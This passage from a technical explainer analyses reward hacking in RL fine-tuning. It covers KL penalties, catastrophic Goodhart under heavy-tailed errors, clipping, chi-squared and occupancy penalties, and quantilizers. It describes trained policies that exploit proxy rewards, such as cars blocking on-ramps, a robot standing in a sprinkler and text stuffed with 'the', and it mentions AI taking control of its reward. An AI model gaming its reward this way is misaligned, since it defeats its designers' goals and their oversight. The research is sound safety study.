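The ceiling applies to the average score, so training still favours individual answers that score higher. In the example, a ceiling of 1 on each answer's score would instead give the exploit the same score as the improved answer, so the exploit would stay 99 times less common at every β. Expected true utility would then rise steadily towards 0.94 as the penalty weakens. But to set that ceiling, the designer would have to know that no good answer deserves a score above 1.

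## Why a KL penalty can fail when reward errors have heavy tails

In the three-answer example, a large enough β keeps the exploit rare because the reward model overrates it by a fixed 9 points. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved that no β is large enough if the errors have heavy tails. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy, but do no better than it on true utility. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

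### Heavy and light tails

The reward error X has a heavy tail if large errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential. Formally, for every a > 0,

e^(ax)·P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

Otherwise the tail is light. If P(X > x) = x⁻³ for every x above 1, an error above 100 is a thousand times as rare as an error above 10. If instead P(X > x) = e^(−x), an error above 100 is about 10³⁹ times as rare as one above 10, and under a normal distribution it is rarer still. The exponential distribution is on the boundary but counts as light-tailed, because the product above stays at 1 when a = 1.

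### High reward at almost no KL cost

To build one of these policies, choose a threshold t and let q be the probability that the reference policy produces a response with an error above t. The new policy produces such responses with probability p = c/t. Within each of the two groups, above and below t, it keeps the relative probabilities of the responses unchanged. The expected error then rises by

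(p − q) × (average error above t − average error below t).

The average error above t is more than t, and q is tiny compared with p, so the gain is at least about c. The KL divergence depends only on p and q:

KL = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

If P(X > x) = x⁻³ and c = 10, then at t = 1,000 the new policy raises the probability of errors above t from 10⁻⁹ to c/t = 0.01. Those errors average 1,500, so the expected error rises by about 15. The KL divergence is 0.01 × ln(10⁷) − 0.01, or about 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the probability rises from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ and the errors average 1.5 million. The expected error again rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats.

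The table shows the KL divergence, in nats, needed to raise the probability of errors above t to 10/t for three error distributions. The gain is about 15 for the power law and about 10 for the other two.

| Threshold t | P(X > x) = x⁻³ | P(X > x) = e^(−x) | Standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

The KL divergence is never more than (c/t)·ln(1/q). Under a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. Under an exponential tail, ln(1/q) grows in proportion to t and the divergence levels off. Under a normal tail, ln(1/q) grows with t², so using rarer errors requires more divergence. The way to raise the average of a normally distributed error by ten standard deviations with the least divergence is to shift the whole distribution, which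 takes 10²/2 = 50 nats.

A stronger penalty doesn't help, because c can be as large as we like. With c = 10,000 and t = 10⁹, the power law gives a gain of about 15,000 at a KL divergence of 0.0005 nats. Even at β = 1,000, the penalty on that policy is only half a point of reward. The penalized objective therefore has no maximum at any β, and a fixed limit on KL divergence fails for the same reason.

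Kwa and colleagues show that a language model could carry out this change. The reward depends only on the finished response, so the new policy can multiply the probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its score. A model that chooses one token at a time can produce any distribution over responses, given the right rule for choosing the next token. They apply the construction to the proxy reward itself, which has a heavy tail if X does and V doesn't.

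At t = 1,000,000, the new policy departs from the reference policy in only about one response in 100,000. If true utility V is light-tailed, a KL divergence close to zero provably leaves almost no room for V's average to rise, so the designers get a huge proxy reward and practically no improvement. If V is also heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence does not constrain V's average either, and it could even fall sharply.

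### How much light tails guarantee

The paper also proves that if X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the best policy's expected true utility grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence matters because it gives V the same distribution under the best policy as it would have with a perfect reward.

The theorem needs tails lighter than every exponential, such as normal tails. It fails for exactly exponential tails, although they count as light. Let true utility V be standard normal and let the error X be exponential with mean 1, independent of V. For any β above 1, the best policy raises the average of V from 0 to 1/β and the average of X from 1 to β/(β − 1). At β = 2 these averages are 0.5 and 2, and at β = 1.1 they are 0.91 and 11. At β = 1 the normalizing sum Z is infinite, and no best policy exists. For β below 1, a policy can raise the average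 error by c with a KL divergence of no more than about c nats. This raises the penalized reward by about (1 − β)c, and c has no upper bound. There is therefore no limit to take as β approaches zero, and expected true utility stays below 1 for every β at which a best policy exists.

A KL budget still works in this case. Every finite budget corresponds to a penalty with β above 1, never below. For example, a budget of 8 nats gives the same policy as β = 1.1.

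Heavy tails can also make methods without a KL penalty fail. Kwa and colleagues studied a policy that draws responses from the reference policy and keeps only those with U above a threshold. If X is independent of V and has a much heavier tail, the average true utility of the kept responses approaches the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. (The proof requires a slightly stronger condition on X than the definition above.)

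This happens because good responses are barely more likely than others to pass a high threshold when the error has a heavy tail. If the error X satisfies P(X > x) = x⁻³ and the threshold is 1,000, a response with V = 3 needs an error above 997, and a response with V = 0 needs one above 1,000. The first response is only 0.9 percent more likely to pass. With a standard normal error and a threshold of 10, they need errors above 7 and 10, and the first is about 170 billion times as likely to pass.

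They also simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536. In most of the simulations, true utility V had twice the standard deviation of the error X, so the proxy was fairly accurate on ordinary samples. With normal errors, true utility rose throughout. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it usually rose and then began to fall at around n = 100 to 1,000. With errors from a Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance, it never rose appreciably.

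### Overoptimization with light tails

The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured does not necessarily mean that the reward errors had heavy tails, because light-tailed errors can also do harm. Kwa and colleagues say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, but they think a more likely explanation is that error and true utility depend on each other. A policy that seeks out large errors may then also produce responses people dislike, such as the exploit in the three-answer example.

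Requiring the proxy to be unbiased does not solve this problem. In one counterexample, the true utility V is standard normal. The error X is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error is therefore light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V. But a response is far more likely to pass a high threshold because of a large error than because of a large V, so nearly all the responses that pass have V between −1 and 1.

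The paper gives the limit of the average true utility of responses that pass the threshold as 0, but it is 1, because within the band a response with a higher V needs a smaller error to pass. At a threshold of 10, a large enough error is about 180 times as likely at V = 1 as at V = −1, and this ratio grows with the threshold. The counterexample still works, because with independent errors of the same kind the average would grow without bound.

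A small change to the example reproduces overoptimization, even though the errors are light-tailed and unbiased throughout. Suppose the noisy band runs from −2 to −1, so that the reward model is unreliable only on fairly bad responses. The tilted policy's expected true utility rises from 0 under the reference policy to 0.72 at β = 1, falls to −0.60 at β = 0.5, and approaches −1 as β goes to zero. At first the policy mainly gains good responses, but as the penalty weakens further, overrated bad responses replace them.

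Best-of-n can overoptimize even when the reward has a fixed range. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and tested language models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with checkable answers. As n rose towards 1,024, accuracy typically rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish two outcomes of optimizing a measure too far. Under a weak Goodhart's law, further optimization doesn't help the true goal, and under a strong one it does harm. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which occurs. Catastrophic Goodhart is closer to the weak form, despite its name, because true utility ends up at its starting level.

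*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the true goal, and shows that the outcome then depends on more than the error's tail. In one of its examples, large errors occur mainly where the true goal is low. Optimizing the measure then drives the goal towards zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. A trainer therefore cannot tell whether it is safe to weaken the penalty just from knowing that a reward model's errors are light-tailed.

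### Measured tails

Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a much more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. They included one outlier, and the Hill estimator, which measures how slowly the largest values thin out, was near 0.20 for the highest scores. A steady 0.20 would indicate a tail like x⁻⁵, but the estimate fluctuated when the researchers included lower scores, so they judged the data consistent with a light tail.

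Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for them by changing tokens step by step to raise Starling's reward. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts, and its probability under Llama was about e^(−1340). A policy that used this sequence in 1 percent of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in expected reward. A policy with the same KL divergence could instead produce only the top-scoring 1 in 600,000 of Llama's ordinary responses, which would raise the reward far more.

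Later measurements mostly agree. For *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) drew 5,000 completions from each of several partial solutions to competition mathematics problems and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model. The bulk of the scores was often skewed, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. Hsu and colleagues found that tails varied widely from prompt to prompt, but they define "heavy" differently. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they call a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum.

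Estimates of how heavy a tail is can easily mislead. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) estimated the tail index of toxicity scores for language-model outputs. This index is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a power law. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Scores between 0 and 1 also seemed to have very heavy tails, with an index of around 1, but the index fell to about zero when Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale.

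Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a parametric model to the tail or check whether their estimates were stable. Zhou still considers their conclusion consistent with the corrected toxicity results. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two tail indices takes about 1,570 observations in each tail, but the top 5 percent of Starling's scores on Llama's texts contains 800.

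A larger sample would not rule out a heavy tail either. Scores could look normal in every sample of 16,000 and still have a heavy tail that begins at one response in a million, and the construction depends only on the far tail. X and V could also both be heavy-tailed while U is light-tailed, if their extremes cancel, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

The tail can also change during training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a policy to exploit weaknesses in a Skywork reward model, the policy's scores developed a heavier upper tail than that of a normal distribution. The theorem concerns the tail under the reference policy, so this does not show that the KL penalty had failed in the way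 the theorem describes. The heavier tail would matter more if a trainer reset the reference policy during training, because the exploiting policy could then become the new reference.

### Whether training would find these policies

The theorem proves that these policies exist, but training still has to find them. An earlier blog post on the work, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, warned that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the reference policy by its actions. One reader objected that training would first have to sample some of the extreme responses, and that rewards large enough to change the policy would stand out as outliers. An author accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult".

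In the power-law example, the policies with the lowest KL divergence are also the hardest to discover by sampling. At t = 1,000, the reference policy produces an error above the threshold once in a billion responses, so a training run with two million responses has about a 0.2 percent chance of sampling one. At t = 1,000,000, the KL divergence is 500 times smaller, but errors above the threshold are a billion times rarer.

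That protection disappears if a policy can reach large errors gradually. Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO and used a reward model's score as the true utility. The proxy reward was that score plus an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often a response used the word "the". A controller adjusted β to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the model used "the" more than usual but still wrote reasonable text. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

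The reader also described a less likely route, in which a model works out how its reward is calculated and produces an extreme response it never tried in training. The author was concerned that people might not see the outliers under future training methods that optimize better and are harder to inspect.

Even if training finds large errors, the KL divergence need not go to zero. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow, in which case true utility might grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget. A policy might be able to change the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward and how extreme each exploit is. In the power-law example, errors above 1,000 yield about 100 points of reward per nat, and errors above 1,000,000 yield about 52,000. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,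 the first half nat used to improve it yields one point. A policy pursuing the proxy therefore gains by using less of its budget on quality and more on extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues argue that training pushes the policy in this direction, but they don't prove that it would move the whole budget to extreme errors.

Zhang and colleagues tested a language model on heavy-tailed rewards, which they made by raising the size of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. This leaves the order of the responses unchanged. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference policy. The gold score was much more stable with penalties that weight large probability ratios more heavily. But raising the scores to a power affects more than the tail. At the eighth power, a score of 3 becomes 6,561, while the KL coefficient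 β stayed at 1 throughout, so some of the collapse may come from a penalty that had become weak relative to the reward.

### Bounded rewards and clipping

A language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum response length can produce only finitely many responses, so its reward has a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues accept this, but treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and follows a heavy-tailed distribution up to its maximum.

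How much comfort the maximum gives depends on its size. Suppose all rewards lie within a range of width M. To turn the reference policy into the trained one, we have to move some amount of probability δ from certain responses to others, and each unit we move changes the reward by at most M. The gain is therefore at most M·δ. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, states that δ is at most √(KL/2), so

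gain in expected reward ≤ M·√(KL/2).

If M is 20, the gain is at most 5.5 at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats and at most 0.24 at 0.0003 nats. The unclipped power law gave a gain of 15 at both divergences. If M is a billion, the limit at 0.0003 nats is about 12 million, which is too high to offer any protection.

The same inequality, with M as the range of V, limits how far true utility can fall. This bound is often loose. In the three-answer example at β = 1, V has a range of 6 and the KL divergence is 0.196 nats, so the bound on the loss is 1.9, while the actual loss is 0.097.

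Clipping replaces every reward above a ceiling with the ceiling and every reward below a floor with the floor, which lets the trainer choose M. Researchers who train agents on Atari games commonly clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. But clipping can introduce its own error when large values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

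The ceiling has to apply to each response. If it applies only to the average reward, heavy tails make the problem worse. Once the average is close to the ceiling, the policy can improve the objective only by reducing its KL divergence, and it can keep a high average with the least divergence by occasionally producing responses with extreme reward errors. Moskovitz and colleagues limit average scores, so their method would have this weakness if the scores had heavy tails.

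Clipping also leaves every error inside the range unchanged. In the three-answer example, the rewards run only from 0 to 4, but a weak KL penalty still leads to the exploit.

### A low commission and a capped one

In Holmström's manipulation example, the cost of faking grows with the square of the amount faked, so a worker on a lower bonus rate fakes less. KL divergence grows in the same way when reward errors are normal, since raising the average error by s standard deviations requires s²/2 nats. When errors have heavy tails, a much larger average error can require hardly any more KL divergence, as if faking a larger figure cost the worker hardly any more.

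A large β does not limit the proxy reward, just as a low commission does not limit the earnings of a trader who can record a false profit of any size with the same effort and risk of discovery. At a commission of 1 percent, a false profit of $1 billion earns the trader $10 million. If the employer cuts the commission to 0.1 percent, the trader can record a false profit of $10 billion and earn the same amount.

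A $50,000 cap on the trader's bonus limits what the trader can collect, whatever the commission rate. The cap has to apply to each trader, because a $50,000 cap on the average bonus of a thousand traders would still let one of them collect $50 million. Like clipping, it also removes the reward for any real profit beyond the amount that earns the maximum bonus, and a trader can still collect the full $50,000 by reporting a false profit of that amount.

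## Other distances, and the trouble with the reference policy

Clipping the reward stops an extreme error from dominating training, but a trainer can also leave the reward unchanged and penalize large changes in probability more heavily. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio π/π₀, so making a rare response ten million times as common adds only about 16 nats per unit of probability moved to it. The policy may need to move only 0.01 units, which adds about 0.16 nats.

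### Charging for the ratio itself

Chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π₀(y)·[π(y)/π₀(y) − 1]²

The chi-squared divergence equals the average of π/π₀ over the trained policy's responses, minus 1. A policy that keeps a fraction p of the reference policy's output has a chi-squared divergence of 1/p − 1. Discarding half the output gives a divergence of 1. Keeping one response in 22,000 gives a divergence of about 22,000, while the KL divergence is 10 nats.

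Chi-squared divergence limits how far training can raise the average of any score. Write w for the ratio π/π₀ and E₀ for an average under the reference policy. Since w averages 1 under that policy,

gain in U = E₀[(w − 1)·(U − E₀[U])].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. Therefore

gain in U ≤ √(χ²·Var₀(U)),

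where Var₀(U) is the variance of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The tail of U can be heavy, as long as this variance is finite. With V in place of U, the same inequality limits how far true utility can fall.

In the power-law example, where P(X > x) = x⁻³, the error has a variance of 0.75. The policy with a threshold of t = 1,000 raised the probability of errors above t from 10⁻⁹ to 0.01, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Its chi-squared divergence is about 0.01²/10⁻⁹ = 100,000. At t = 1,000,000, the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats, but the chi-squared divergence rises to 100 million. Any policy that raises the average error by 15 needs a chi-squared divergence of at least 15²/0.75 = 300. If the penalty is β times χ², the gain minus the penalty cannot exceed Var₀(U)/(4β), so a policy can no longer increase this difference without limit by making errors rarer and larger.

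The protection disappears when the variance is infinite. If P(X > x) = x^(−1.5), a policy built in the same way with t = 10⁶ raises the average error by 30 at a chi-squared divergence of only 0.1. With t = 10¹², the average error rises by the same amount at a divergence of 0.0001.

A chi-squared penalty also changes how the best policy responds to scores. Setting the derivative of E[U] − β·χ² to zero, with a multiplier to make the probabilities add up to 1, gives

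π(y) = π₀(y)·[1 + (U(y) − E₀[U])/(2β)],

as long as no probability becomes negative. The factor grows in a straight line with the score, where the KL penalty's factor grows exponentially. The gain in true utility is then Cov₀(U, V)/(2β), with the covariance taken under the reference policy. With a KL penalty, the covariance that matters is the one under the current policy, and it can change sign as β falls.

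In the three-answer example, this covariance is 0.069. Expected true utility rises steadily as β falls, reaching 0.77 at β ≈ 0.05, where the plain answer's probability hits zero. Below that, the exploit starts to displace the improved answer, and the policy becomes worse than the reference policy below β ≈ 0.01. With the best KL penalty, expected true utility reached only about 0.12. At its peak, the chi-squared policy is 2.3 nats from the reference policy, a distance at which the tilted policy is far worse than the reference policy. The example suits the chi-squared penalty because the exploit is much rarer than the improved answer. If the best answers were rare, the same penalty would limit their probability.

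### Comparisons that cover too little

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the inequality to reward errors. They study offline training, in which the trainer has a fixed set of comparisons between the reference policy's responses and cannot collect more. Such data contain little information about responses the reference policy rarely gives. If the reward model has a mean squared error of ε² under the reference policy, its average error under the trained policy is at most

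√((1 + χ²)·ε²).

In the three-answer example, the exploit's error of 9 makes ε² equal to 0.081. A policy that always gives the exploit has a chi-squared divergence of 999, so the limit on its average error is √(1,000 × 0.081) = 9, which equals its actual average error. KL divergence sets no such limit, as the power-law example showed.

A trainer with patchy data should be pessimistic about responses the data do not cover. Huang and colleagues consider KL regularization too weak because the penalty grows too slowly to make the policy avoid those responses.

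Their remedy, χPO, is a small change to DPO. DPO compares two responses by their values of β·ln w. χPO uses β·(w + ln w) instead and clips the difference if it becomes too large. This corresponds to a penalty of β times the KL divergence plus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence. χPO keeps the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can push a response's probability to zero, which breaks the derivation of DPO.

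The added w penalizes large ratios more heavily. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.05, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to e²⁰, or about 485 million. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about 18.

Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee that compares the trained policy with any other policy π\* the trainer might have wanted. With n comparisons and a suitable β, the trained policy's expected true utility falls short of π\*'s by at most a constant times

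√(C/n), where C = 1 + χ²(π\*‖π₀).

C measures how poorly the data cover π\*. It is 1 for the reference policy and 10 for a policy that gives only the best tenth of the reference policy's responses, so matching that second policy to the same accuracy takes about ten times as much data. The amount of data DPO needs depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, even when the trainer wants to match a well-covered one.

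The constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the suitable β depends on C, which the trainer does not know. Setting β proportional to 1/√n does not require knowing C, but it weakens the guarantee from √(C/n) to C/√n. The proof also assumes that a single score for each response explains people's preferences. Huang and colleagues show that no method can achieve an equally strong guarantee without this assumption.

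One of their examples shows how the two penalties work when data is missing. Suppose the reference policy gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each appear once in 2,000 attempts. Everything else the policy produces is worth 0. About 14 percent of the time, a set of 1,000 comparisons contains neither rare answer. There is then no data to tell the two apart, and the reward model may swap their scores.

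If it does, a KL penalty with β = 0.05 gives the worthless rare answer a probability of 96 percent, while χPO's penalty gives it 0.5 percent. Tuning β separately for each penalty narrows the gap. The KL penalty then loses 0.03 in true utility compared with always giving the decent answer, and χPO's penalty loses 0.003. Huang and colleagues extend the example to a case in which DPO does badly at every β.

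They tested χPO by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won against a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
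| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual DPO setting, with β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the noise. χPO's advantage appears when β is poorly chosen or training runs too long. Part of that advantage is automatic, because χPO adds a second penalty to the KL penalty and so restrains the policy more at the same β. Its policies did stay much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence. The experiment tested only two values of β, which is too few to show whether DPO with a stronger penalty would have done as well.

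### Penalizing where a policy ends up

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also recommend chi-squared divergence, but they change what it measures. In tasks with many steps, a policy can stay close to the reference policy at every step and still reach very different states. In one of their simulations, the policy controls insulin for patients with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy reward emphasizes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step lets patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

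Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize differences in the occupancy measure. This is how often a policy visits each state, or each pair of state and action, with less weight on later steps. It can't be calculated directly for a complex task, so they train a second network to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the reference policy's, and use its output to estimate the ratio of their frequencies under the two policies.

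Their theory starts from a definition. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true utility is positive under the reference policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing it leaves true utility below the reference policy's. Measure U and V in standard deviations under the reference policy. The proxy is then U = rV + √(1 − r²)·W, where W has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with V. Training can raise the average of W by at most √χ², so

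gain in V ≥ (1/r)·[gain in U − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

In the three-answer example, r is 0.63. For the KL-penalized policy at β = 2, the bound guarantees a gain in true utility of at least 0.020, and the actual gain is 0.024. At β = 1, it guarantees no gain, and true utility falls. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give such a bound in tasks with many steps.

They tried the penalties on five tasks. In a traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true utility is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway moved freely. In a pandemic simulation, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy omits their political cost. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but it can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look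 watered. The last task was RLHF, with a large reward model as the true utility and a small one as the proxy.

The table gives the median true utility over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better throughout. The figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
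| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| Trained on true utility | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

In the glucose task, nearly all the improvement came from penalizing the states visited, and the choice of divergence made little difference. That choice mattered more in the tomato task. In the pandemic task, no penalty came close to matching training on the true utility, and the best result (−10.24) came from a KL penalty on states alone. For RLHF, the gap between 16.81 and 16.94 is smaller than the spread between the KL runs.

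Penalties on states and on actions are equivalent in ordinary RLHF, because the model gives one response and the episode ends. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, where early actions determine what the model encounters later.

The comparison depends on knowing the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by measuring true utility. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that this is infeasible because the true utility is unknown during training. They also found that the second network received too little training, so the policies still visited states that the reference policy never did. More training reduced such visits considerably.

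Liu and colleagues propose training against the worst reward function that has correlation r with the proxy. In the same units, its guarantee is

gain in V ≥ r·(gain in U) − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − (gain in U)²).

This is the tightest bound possible for a given r. It is positive in exactly the same cases as the earlier one, when the gain in U exceeds √((1 − r²)·χ²), so it doesn't certify any more policies as improvements. But it gives a better estimate of the size of the gain, and therefore a better objective for training. When Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations, their policies had higher and steadier average results in the traffic and pandemic tasks over a wide range of r. The trainer still has to choose r without seeing the true utility. Liu and colleagues chose the value whose policy had the best worst-case result, but acknowledge that changing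 r also changes what counts as the worst case.

### Capping the ratio

Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the ratio π/π₀ directly. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of her work, gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Her alternative to a maximizer, published in 2016, is the quantilizer. It ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their reference probabilities. With q = 0.1, it behaves as the reference policy does on its best-scoring tenth of occasions.

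No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Suppose each action has some hidden cost c(y) ≥ 0 that the proxy omits. Then

E[c] = Σ π(y)·c(y) ≤ Σ [π₀(y)/q]·c(y) = E₀[c]/q.

At q = 0.1, the average hidden cost is at most ten times the reference policy's, whatever the cost is and however badly the proxy measures it. Taylor also proved that no other method has a better guarantee. If a policy makes some action m times as likely as it is under the reference policy, and all the hidden cost lies in that action, the policy's average hidden cost is m times the reference policy's.

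In the three-answer example, sampling from the top tenth (q = 0.1) gives the improved answer 99 percent of the time and the exploit 1 percent, so expected true utility is 0.94. At q = 0.01, the exploit's share rises to 10 percent and expected true utility falls to 0.40. At q = 0.001, only the exploit is left. Best-of-n has the same kind of protection, because it never multiplies an answer's probability by more than n.

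A quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, so an enormous reward error affects it no more than a moderate one, but this does not make it useful when errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues studied a quantilizer that keeps only responses above a threshold, and its true utility fell back to the reference policy's average as the threshold rose. The cost bound is also weak if the reference policy occasionally does something disastrous. The cap on how much a quantilizer can raise probabilities has to apply to a whole course of action, because choosing from the top tenth at each of ten successive steps can make a sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

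Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee also depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. The guarantee requires a limit on how much the proxy can underrate an action. If the proxy can underrate actions without limit but can overrate them only by a limited amount, either imitating the demonstrations or maximizing the proxy has the better guarantee. If it can do both without limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

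Carey also tested quantilizers on three games, using recordings of human play as the reference. In one, the player has to drive a car out of a valley to a finish line, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. In another, a simulated robot is supposed to hop forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. The third is a pinball game with a known trick, in which the player traps the ball between two bumpers and scores indefinitely.

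Quantilizers had higher true scores than proxy maximizers in all three games. They beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and by a substantial margin only with q = 0.01. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee applied only in Pinball. Carey's quantilizers were networks trained to copy the best-scoring recordings, so some of the shortfall may come from imperfect copying.

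### An imitator that can't rule things out

All of these limits are relative to the reference policy. That policy is usually an imitator, trained to predict what people would write or do, and a policy close to the imitator is not necessarily close to the people it imitates. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so A can be infinitely far from C even if A is near B and B is near C.

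Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 percent. Training an imitator reduces KL(person‖imitator), which is only 0.01 nats here because it averages over the person's actions. A trained policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes the action the person never takes.

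A better imitator would reduce the 1 percent, but Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal one can't eliminate such possibilities in new situations. Their ideal is a Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the person acts. Each hypothesis is a program with an initial weight of 2^(−length), where length is in bits, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. As the imitator observes the person, hypotheses that predict badly lose weight.

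For any hypothesis that has predicted well so far, we can write a second program that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, and from then on predicts whatever earns a high proxy reward. The second program needs Δ more bits to describe the event and the reward and to search for a good policy. No amount of data from before the event can separate the two programs, so the second keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.

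When the event happens, the imitator therefore still assigns the reward-seeking behavior a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ). A trained policy can adopt that behavior outright with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ·ln 2 nats. If Δ is 20 bits, these bounds are about one in a million and 14 nats.

The policy incurs this penalty only once. After the switch, the imitator's predictions come increasingly from the hypothesis that the person now seeks reward, so continuing to seek reward adds almost nothing to the penalty, however long the task, while the reward keeps accumulating. If the switch earns an extra 0.1 per step and β is 1, the extra reward offsets the penalty after about 140 steps. The same β therefore restrains a policy less in a long task than in a short one.

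More training data helps very little. It only reduces the number of unprecedented events, and the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns an idealized predictor that nobody can build. Its importance for safety also depends on their premise that near-maximal reward would often require dangerous behavior, such as taking control of the reward itself. They do not conclude that another familiar distance would be better. A limit on the total probability moved would be worse, because training would then raise the probability of only reward-maximizing actions, even with a perfect reference policy. A KL penalty at least prevents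 the trained system from taking actions to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

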